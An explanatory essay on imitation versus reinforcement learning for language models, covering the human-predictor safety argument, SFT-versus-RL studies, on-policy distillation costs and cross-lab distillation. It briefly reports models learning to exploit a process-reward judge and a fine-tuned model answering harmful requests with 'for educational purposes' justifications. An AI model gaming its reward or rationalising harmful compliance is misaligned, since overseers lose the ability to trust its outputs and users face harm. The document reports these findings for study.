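Even a complete record of a person's reasoning may not suit a model. Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors considered this problem in 2023 when they asked whether a model that only predicts humans could compete with an agent. They expected such a model to match agents up to the level of very capable people, because predicting someone who plans includes predicting the plan. But they saw a difficulty in how the model would manage its own thinking.

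Some of this thinking happens inside the network while it predicts a single token. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect this internal thinking to be a major obstacle, because any good predictor has to learn which details to use its limited capacity on. They were more concerned about written reasoning. A model that reasons step by step has to divide a question into parts that are easier for it than the whole, but a model predicting a human will divide the question in a way that suits a human.

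Suppose a programming task uses an obscure library and requires keeping track of forty variables. A person might spend most of the time reading the library's documentation and keep track of the variables by glancing at the screen. A model might know the library from pretraining but lose track of the variables unless it writes down their values. If it imitated the person, it would waste steps on the documentation and skip the notes it needs.

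Hubinger and colleagues called this a "serious problem" and proposed two remedies. A developer could have the model predict a person, or a group of people, whose strengths and weaknesses resemble its own. But the closer the resemblance, the more likely the model is to treat the supposed human as an AI. The developer could instead have the model predict a human whose job is to divide problems in a way that suits an AI. That suggests that AIs exist in the human's world, though not that the human is one.

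Both conclusions matter because the approach's safety depends on the model predicting humans rather than AIs that might be malign. Hubinger and colleagues thought the second remedy might be less risky, but considered neither a complete solution.

RL avoids the problem by reinforcing whatever way of dividing the work works for this particular model. The earlier experiment with forced pauses is consistent with this, since writing "Wait" at fixed points hurt a model that had not learned where a change of direction would help. AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order, since it understood ladders only late in training, while human beginners learn this type of capture early. But RL does not guarantee that the model's reasoning is still a prediction of what a careful human would write, so a developer who relies on RL gives up part of the safety case for predictors.

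The evidence that a mismatch hurts imitation is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, imitating a larger model's solutions made a smaller model slightly worse, and they suggest that a weaker learner can't always follow an expert's leaps of reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that weak models copied the length of the reasoning without learning to use it. But their 14-billion-parameter model gained more than 50 points on AIME by imitating the reasoning of a model more than twice its size.

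Differences in ability therefore do not rule out imitation, at least when the learner is strong enough and trains for long enough. But Ren and colleagues' experiments used other language models as demonstrators, which probably resemble the learner much more than a human does.

### Success is easier to check than to demonstrate

A person can check a completed sudoku in a minute but may need an hour to fill one in. When a program can check the answers, RL has an advantage because it can keep testing new attempts without anyone supplying a solution.

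RL's benefit is harder to explain when the developer has no independent check and learns the reward from the same data that could have trained the model directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* studies this using pairs of summaries in which people marked the one they preferred. A developer can train the model directly on these pairs, making the preferred summaries more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Alternatively, the developer can first train a reward model on the pairs to predict which summary people will prefer. The language model then writes new summaries, the reward model ranks them, and the language model learns from the ranking.

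In principle, the indirect way should have no advantage. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data does, and the new summaries come with no new human judgements. A language model can also serve as a reward model, because the log-probability it gives a text is a score. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two ways lead to the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum.

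In practice, the indirect method worked better. After one round of direct training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. A second round of direct training raised this to 52.2%, while a second round that used the reward model's rankings of 25 new summaries per prompt raised it to 59.3%. Both second rounds used the same human data, loss function and number of training steps.

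The proposed explanation is that a rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than a rule for writing one, and neural networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples. The reward model therefore learns a fairly accurate rule from limited data. The second stage adds no information, but it makes a good policy easier to find by searching only among policies that do well by that rule, instead of every policy that could fit the data.

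Recognising a good summary seemed to need less capacity than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, and an unnecessarily large reward model gave no further benefit.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. One test limited summaries to two words, so there was almost nothing to plan. The indirect method scored 23.2%, compared with 21.9% for the direct one. Another test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the right order. To check a summary by this measure, a model would have to know the reference, and then it could just copy the reference. The indirect method scored 0.352 and the direct one 0.354, while a second round of direct training scored 0.358.

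These tests make the explanation credible but don't prove it, since a two-word limit changes more than the difficulty of planning. The experiment also used online DPO, which learns from ranked pairs of the model's own answers, so that both approaches could use the same loss function. Like RL, online DPO relies on fresh attempts, but it is not an ordinary policy gradient method. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts a larger advantage on agentic tasks that need longer planning, but did not test any such tasks.

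RL has the greatest advantage when success is easy to recognise and no human or program already has a good way to achieve it. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a program can easily check whether every box is on its target, but RL is not necessary because a search program can find the solution and its moves can serve as demonstrations.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Several studies have trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning and by RL, then tested both versions under changed conditions. The best known is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025). In one task, a model with 11 billion parameters followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Before the two versions were trained separately, the model chose the right action 80.8% of the time with relative directions. Further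 training with compass directions raised this to 91.8% under RL and lowered it to 1.3% under supervised fine-tuning.

The same happened in a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. However, Chu and colleagues applied RL to a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which the model needed to produce answers in a stable format.

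A model that can still navigate could drop to 1.3% if it ignored the new instructions and kept answering "north". In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found such a failure in Sokoban. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then asked them to use other symbols. The models failed completely. But when the old commands still worked, despite the prompt asking for new ones, a Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play, but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that listed the commands, which never changed in training.

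They then changed the training data in two ways, by renaming the commands at random in every example and by adding reasoning to the answers. The table shows the success rates of the Qwen model:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Commands replaced by random symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers with varied commands | 91% | 84% | 9% |
| Answers with reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% |
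| Reasoning and varied commands | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 55% | 10% |

Varied commands taught the model to read the instructions, and reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. With both, supervised fine-tuning clearly beat RL. It also did better in all but one version of the 24 game. In that version, a Llama model had to use five cards instead of four, and it succeeded 37% of the time after RL and 23% after supervised fine-tuning.

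The comparison gives supervised fine-tuning more of an advantage than it appears to. Lin and colleagues got the reasoning from another model that they had first trained on each task with RL, keeping only its correct answers. Because RL had already found the solutions, the study shows that imitation can pass on a flexible skill, but not that it could have discovered the skill. Their own RL runs may also have been weak, since the Llama model solved only 43% of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles after RL.

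Ren and colleagues found another reason why supervised fine-tuning can look worse than it is. After one pass through their mathematics data, their model gained little in some other subjects and became worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it did better than the base model in both. Performance often fell before it recovered, so researchers who stopped early would have concluded that the method does not generalise. However, the longer training also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes".

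More recent work has not settled the matter. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a study of legal translation, found that RL consistently beat supervised fine-tuning. It also cites research on medical questions in which RL was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that carefully filtering the training data can narrow the gap.

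The results are easier to reconcile if the training data matters more than the choice between supervised fine-tuning and RL. Supervised fine-tuning does badly with answers without reasoning, prompts that don't vary, or human solutions that skip steps, but it can match RL when the prompts are varied and the reasoning is complete. RL depends less on good demonstrations because the model writes its own reasoning, so its clearest advantage is in tasks for which nobody has yet produced them.

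### When RL is needed but unavailable

Hubinger's proviso was that if only RL can produce advanced AI, its cost relative to language modelling doesn't matter. This assumes that a developer willing to pay can use RL. But for some tasks, imitation and RL may both be inadequate, because the demonstrations are poor and there is no usable reward.

RL can be impractical simply because attempts take too long. If each attempt takes three months, a run of 1,000 updates would last about 31 years, even if it trains on data eight updates old. A developer can build faster simulations of some long projects, but not of those where the hard part is predicting how people or markets will respond or how experiments will turn out.

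Even a clear result can be a poor reward if it depends mostly on luck. Suppose one way of running a new company raises its chance of success from 10% to 12%. It would take about 3,800 companies run each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Each company would also start in slightly different circumstances, whereas RL compares repeated attempts at the same problem.

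Other tasks, such as choosing a research question or writing a wise policy, have no agreed result to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. RL's need for checkable results could help explain such a gap. But the gap could also arise because progress on open-ended tasks is harder to measure, or because good demonstrations of them are scarce.

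If a task lacks a reward, a developer can try training a model to judge the work, as in the summary experiment. That helps if people can recognise good work when they see it, but much less if the quality of a plan becomes clear only years later, because the model then learns to predict what looks convincing at the time.

The other option is to train on short, checkable tasks and hope that the skills carry over. There is some evidence that they can, since the model that learned from reasoning about Countdown also improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions. But those questions have definite answers too, and the same model became slightly worse at following instructions, falling from 64.2% to 61.3%. These results are weak evidence that practice on puzzles would produce good judgement in a project that lasts for months.

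When RL is unavailable for a task, a team that relies on imitation is at no disadvantage on that task, because its rivals can't use RL either. This holds even if the team's system performs far worse than a system trained with RL on a good reward would. It stops holding only when someone finds a way to make the task checkable, or to practise it faster than real time.

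## Methods between imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation and RL differ in two ways, and developers can choose each separately. One is who produces the text that the model learns from. The other is how often the model gets feedback. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a study from October 2025, classifies three methods this way:

| Method | Who produces the data | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
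| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model (off-policy) | At every token (dense) |
| Reinforcement learning | The model being trained (on-policy) | Once per attempt (sparse) |
| On-policy distillation | The model being trained (on-policy) | At every token (dense) |

Thinking Machines compare the methods to ways of learning chess. A beginner can watch a grandmaster, but the grandmaster's games rarely reach the positions beginners get into. A beginner can also play without help and find out only who won. Playing with a coach who grades every move is the best option if a coach is available.

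### Copying a model trained with RL

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* compares it directly with RL. DeepSeek gave one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 updates of RL on mathematics, programming and science. It fine-tuned another copy on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning by a version of R1:

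| Test | R1 itself | 32B model taught by R1 | 32B model after its own RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The student did better even though the RL run used more than 5 million rollouts (at 512 per update), over six times the number of examples the student saw.

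Smaller models were even less able to find good strategies through RL. In DeepSeek's early experiments, RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. In another run, RL did raise a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score to 22.3%. A model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5%, although it started from a newer base model.

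Like Ren and colleagues' students, the student still depended on RL, but the RL was done on a much larger model. A small model evidently learns more by copying what a large model discovered through RL than by doing RL itself.

Later students have done better. According to Thinking Machines, an 8-billion-parameter student of R1's May 2025 update scored 86% on AIME 2024, higher than the original R1. This student had a newer base model as well as a better teacher, so the teacher may not explain all of the improvement.

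Ordinary distillation needs many more examples as the target score rises. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 examples of another model's reasoning and reached 60% on AIME 2024. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that 70% would take about 2 million examples. The student also learns only from situations that the teacher reached, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

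### A teacher that marks the student's own work

On-policy distillation addresses that weakness in much the same way as DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the trainer records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer and gives its own probability for each of those tokens. It can do this for all of them in parallel, because it doesn't have to write anything.
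3. The trainer compares the two probabilities at each token.
4. The trainer makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

The comparison in step 3 is:

dₜ = log π_student(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The trainer uses −dₜ as the token's advantage in a policy-gradient update. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, dₜ is 2.3 and the update lowers the token's probability. If the teacher instead gave it 0.9, dₜ is −0.59 and the update raises it. The expected value of dₜ over the student's own text is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

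In one example, a student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

Thinking Machines took up the method after the Qwen team reported these results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

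| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In their own test, Thinking Machines started from the model that had reached 60% and raised it to 70% in about 150 updates. This took 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including the teacher's. They estimate that ordinary distillation would need 9 times as many operations to reach 70% if the examples already existed, and 30 times as many if the teacher had to write them.

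A second experiment compared on-policy distillation with RL more directly. Thinking Machines gave a base model 70 updates of RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten updates. It also learned from shorter answers and smaller batches, so distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall than RL.

They concluded that most of the compute in RL goes into searching for a good strategy, and that learning the strategy takes little compute once a model has found it.

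### Which teachers work

In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, a Salesforce study, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the saving from on-policy distillation depends on where the teacher comes from. They compared distillation with GRPO, the RL method behind R1. By their count, GRPO takes 10N operations per token for a student with N parameters, and distillation adds 2 operations per token for each of the teacher's parameters. Distilling a 32-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student therefore takes 2.6 times as much compute per token as GRPO, so distillation can need fewer updates without using less compute.

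Distillation from external teachers, here larger or more thoroughly trained Qwen models, generally did worse than RL for the same compute. In programming, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 46.4% with RL after 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The same model peaked at 36.7% when distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, after 76 times as many operations.

Liu and colleagues also tried mathematics problems that a small student had failed in all 32 attempts and its teacher usually solved. RL still beat distillation, even though it should have had almost nothing to learn from these problems. Students of outside teachers tended to write increasingly long answers until they reached the length limit, so every update took more compute. When the student wrote one answer per prompt instead of eight, distillation beat RL on mathematics, but not on programming or a mixture of subjects.

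The results were very different when the teacher was an RL-trained version of the student. RL used 10.1 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach 33.9% on a set of mathematics tests, and distillation into a fresh copy used 0.2 × 10¹⁸, a 50-fold reduction. This agrees with Thinking Machines' second experiment. But because the teacher is already a mathematics model, a developer who wants only such a model gains nothing from distilling it.

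The Qwen team's tenfold saving is harder to reconcile with these findings. Liu and colleagues also tested students that had first learned from another model's reasoning, as Qwen's had, and RL still did better. But they used only the basic version of the method and mostly small models, so a carefully tuned version may work better. They found that students came closer to their teachers when the two models' most likely next tokens overlapped more at the start, though they tested this with only one student model. A teacher that works very differently from its student may be hard to learn from, even if its answers are good. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a case where the teacher's style helped. The student of an RL-trained teacher learned to give shorter answers, so each update soon took less time than in ordinary RL.

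On-policy distillation is also a poor way to teach a model facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four student models went from almost no correct answers to more than 95% when the task required a new skill, but none got much above 30% when it required facts they had never seen. The teacher assigned high probability to the right digits, but the student could not distinguish them from the alternatives.

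Thinking Machines dealt with this by training in two stages when they built an assistant for their own company. They first used next-token training on internal documents mixed with chat data, which raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. They then trained it with the original model as the teacher, which brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, while the score on company questions rose to 41%.

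Distillation can also save compute for the developer who does the RL first. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model with RL on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into a single student model. The distillation added only about 5% to the compute used to train the two specialists. The whole process used 42% less compute than RL on both subjects together and reached the same accuracy. With four subjects, the saving was 32%. DeepSeek and Moonshot also combined specialists in this way to make DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

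### Keeping only the successful attempts

In rejection sampling, a checker picks out a model's successful attempts, and the model trains on them, so it doesn't need a teacher. DeepSeek used this method partway through R1's training to collect about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek removed correct answers that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages, so the method also improved the model's style.

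Rejection sampling and policy gradients can in principle be the same. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic policy gradient is unaffected by failures and makes each successful answer more likely, just as supervised training on it would. Some researchers hold that rejection sampling does worse, even though it trains on every token. Any difference must come from how developers use the two methods.

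Unlike rejection sampling, policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, which lets the model learn from failures too. Suppose, as Goel and Li did, that successes and failures are equally noisy. The average squared size of an update, which determines how noisy it is, is then proportional to p without a baseline and to p(1 − p) with one, where p is the pass rate. Rejection sampling therefore needs 1/(1 − p) times as many attempts for an equally reliable update, which is 1.1 times as many at a pass rate of 10% and ten times as many at 90%. It should do well on hard problems and badly on problems that the model usually solves.

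The other difference is that developers often collect one large set of successes and train on it for many updates, while the model moves away from the version that generated them. Thinking Machines found that this can do harm even without filtering. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, which should leave a model unchanged on average, and it became worse at following instructions. They attribute this to each batch differing slightly from the model's true distribution. The first updates change the model a little, which makes the remaining data off-policy, and the errors accumulate.

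The gap can be small when developers keep collecting fresh attempts from the model. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that rejection sampling was competitive with GRPO on mathematics. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to dropping problems on which every attempt failed. The criticism therefore applies best to a single large round of rejection sampling, or to problems the model already finds easy.

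### Feedback before the end of an attempt

Developers can also keep the final reward and try to work out which steps earned it. A value function is a network that estimates the chance of success, V, from a partly finished attempt. The credit for step t is the change in that estimate:

Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 20% gets a credit of −0.4. Over a whole attempt, the credits add up to the final reward minus the first estimate, which is the advantage that RL would otherwise give to every step. A perfect value function therefore leaves the total credit unchanged but assigns it to the steps that changed the chance of success.

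PPO, an older RL method, trains a value network alongside the model. GRPO replaces that network with the average score of a group of attempts, which saves memory. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) expected the leading laboratories to keep using versions of PPO because those laboratories have more computing power to spare. DeepSeek tried to use a value function to guide a search through possible answers, as AlphaGo had done for moves in Go. DeepSeek found that text has far more possible continuations than a board game and that an accurate value function was hard to train.

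A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried this too, but had trouble defining a step in general reasoning. Automatic judges might not be accurate enough, and human judges were impractical at that scale. Models also learned to exploit the judge, and retraining it took more compute. DeepSeek still found process rewards useful for ranking finished answers, and it cautioned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

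On-policy distillation avoids the first of these problems by treating every token as a step. Thinking Machines also call its reward "unhackable", because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher considers likely. But this does not guarantee good results, as the runaway answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments show.

When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, it used a method that needs no separate teacher. An attempt at a task could contain hundreds of tool calls. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, it got an error message, tried something else and often finished the task anyway, so the final reward hardly reflected the mistake. Cursor therefore inserted a reminder listing the available tools just before the mistake and computed the model's output probabilities with the reminder in context. It then trained the model to bring its probabilities without the reminder closer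 to those with it, for that turn only, while ordinary RL continued on the whole attempt.

Cursor used the same technique to improve coding style and communication, but did not report how much it contributed to Composer 2.5's results. The technique suits mistakes that are easy to recognise and describe. A person or program still has to detect the mistake and write the hint, so the technique can't find a strategy that nobody knows yet.

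### What a leader pays and what a follower pays

Fine-tuning a smaller student model on the examples created for R1 takes much less compute than training R1 did. DeepSeek says that training R1 and R1-Zero from their base model took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, including 5,000 GPU-hours to create the fine-tuning examples. Those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. By the 6N rule, two or three passes over them with a 32-billion-parameter student take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 2,000 to 3,000 GPU-hours at 23% of the chips' peak speed. An outsider who bought the same number of tokens at $15 per million would pay about $65,000, and more if many of the answers were unusable.

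A follower therefore pays a small fraction of the leader's RL costs, though it gets a weaker model. It also avoids most of the leader's failed experiments, which the 147,000 GPU-hours don't include. A particular developer can thus do without RL if someone else has already done it and allows access to the result, even if RL is necessary for the field as a whole.

The leader has some control over that access. On-policy distillation requires the probabilities the teacher assigns to text the student generated. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but a company that sells access to a closed model can withhold them. It can also show customers a summary instead of the full reasoning. Ren and colleagues' experiment showed that summaries are much less useful to a follower.

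Students also usually perform worse than their teachers. Liu and colleagues found an exception they could not explain, in which a student scored 51% and its teacher 40%. A follower that wants a stronger model can do its own RL after distillation. It would start from a higher pass rate than the leader did, and DeepSeek expected adding RL to improve its distilled models substantially.

Evidence from 2026 shows that distillation is widespread, but not how far a lagging developer can get with it alone. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, describes more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents showing that the practice has spread from universities to industry. According to the article, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation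 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

An October 2026 report by SCSP, an American policy organisation, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives some idea of the scale of distillation. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, by its own count. Kimi K3 scores 158 and Claude Fable 5 scores 163 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP acknowledges that such scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from the companies' own progress.

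Other details suggest that imitation alone was not enough. On the same index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell to about 3 points when DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason largely through DeepSeek's own RL. Kimi K3 combined several specialist models, a method that Liu and colleagues found worked well when the specialists had been trained with RL from the student's own base model. The followers closest to the frontier thus seem to develop their own expertise as well as borrow from others. Borrowing also goes in both directions (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*); for example, Cursor used Kimi K2.5.

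For a team considering slowing down for safety, how its lead would change afterwards matters more than how large it is now. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) separated the abilities Chinese developers create themselves from those they derive from American work, including through distillation. If the leader stopped releasing better models, followers would have nothing new to copy and would have to pay for their own search. If it kept releasing them, followers could imitate them cheaply and shorten the lead it had gained by spending on RL.

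A cautious team could also imitate another company's agent instead of running RL itself. This would save most of the cost of RL and might keep the team competitive, but its model would learn to predict an AI shaped by RL, including any bad habits that appear in the AI's behaviour. The team would not gain the safety advantage that Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get from predicting humans.
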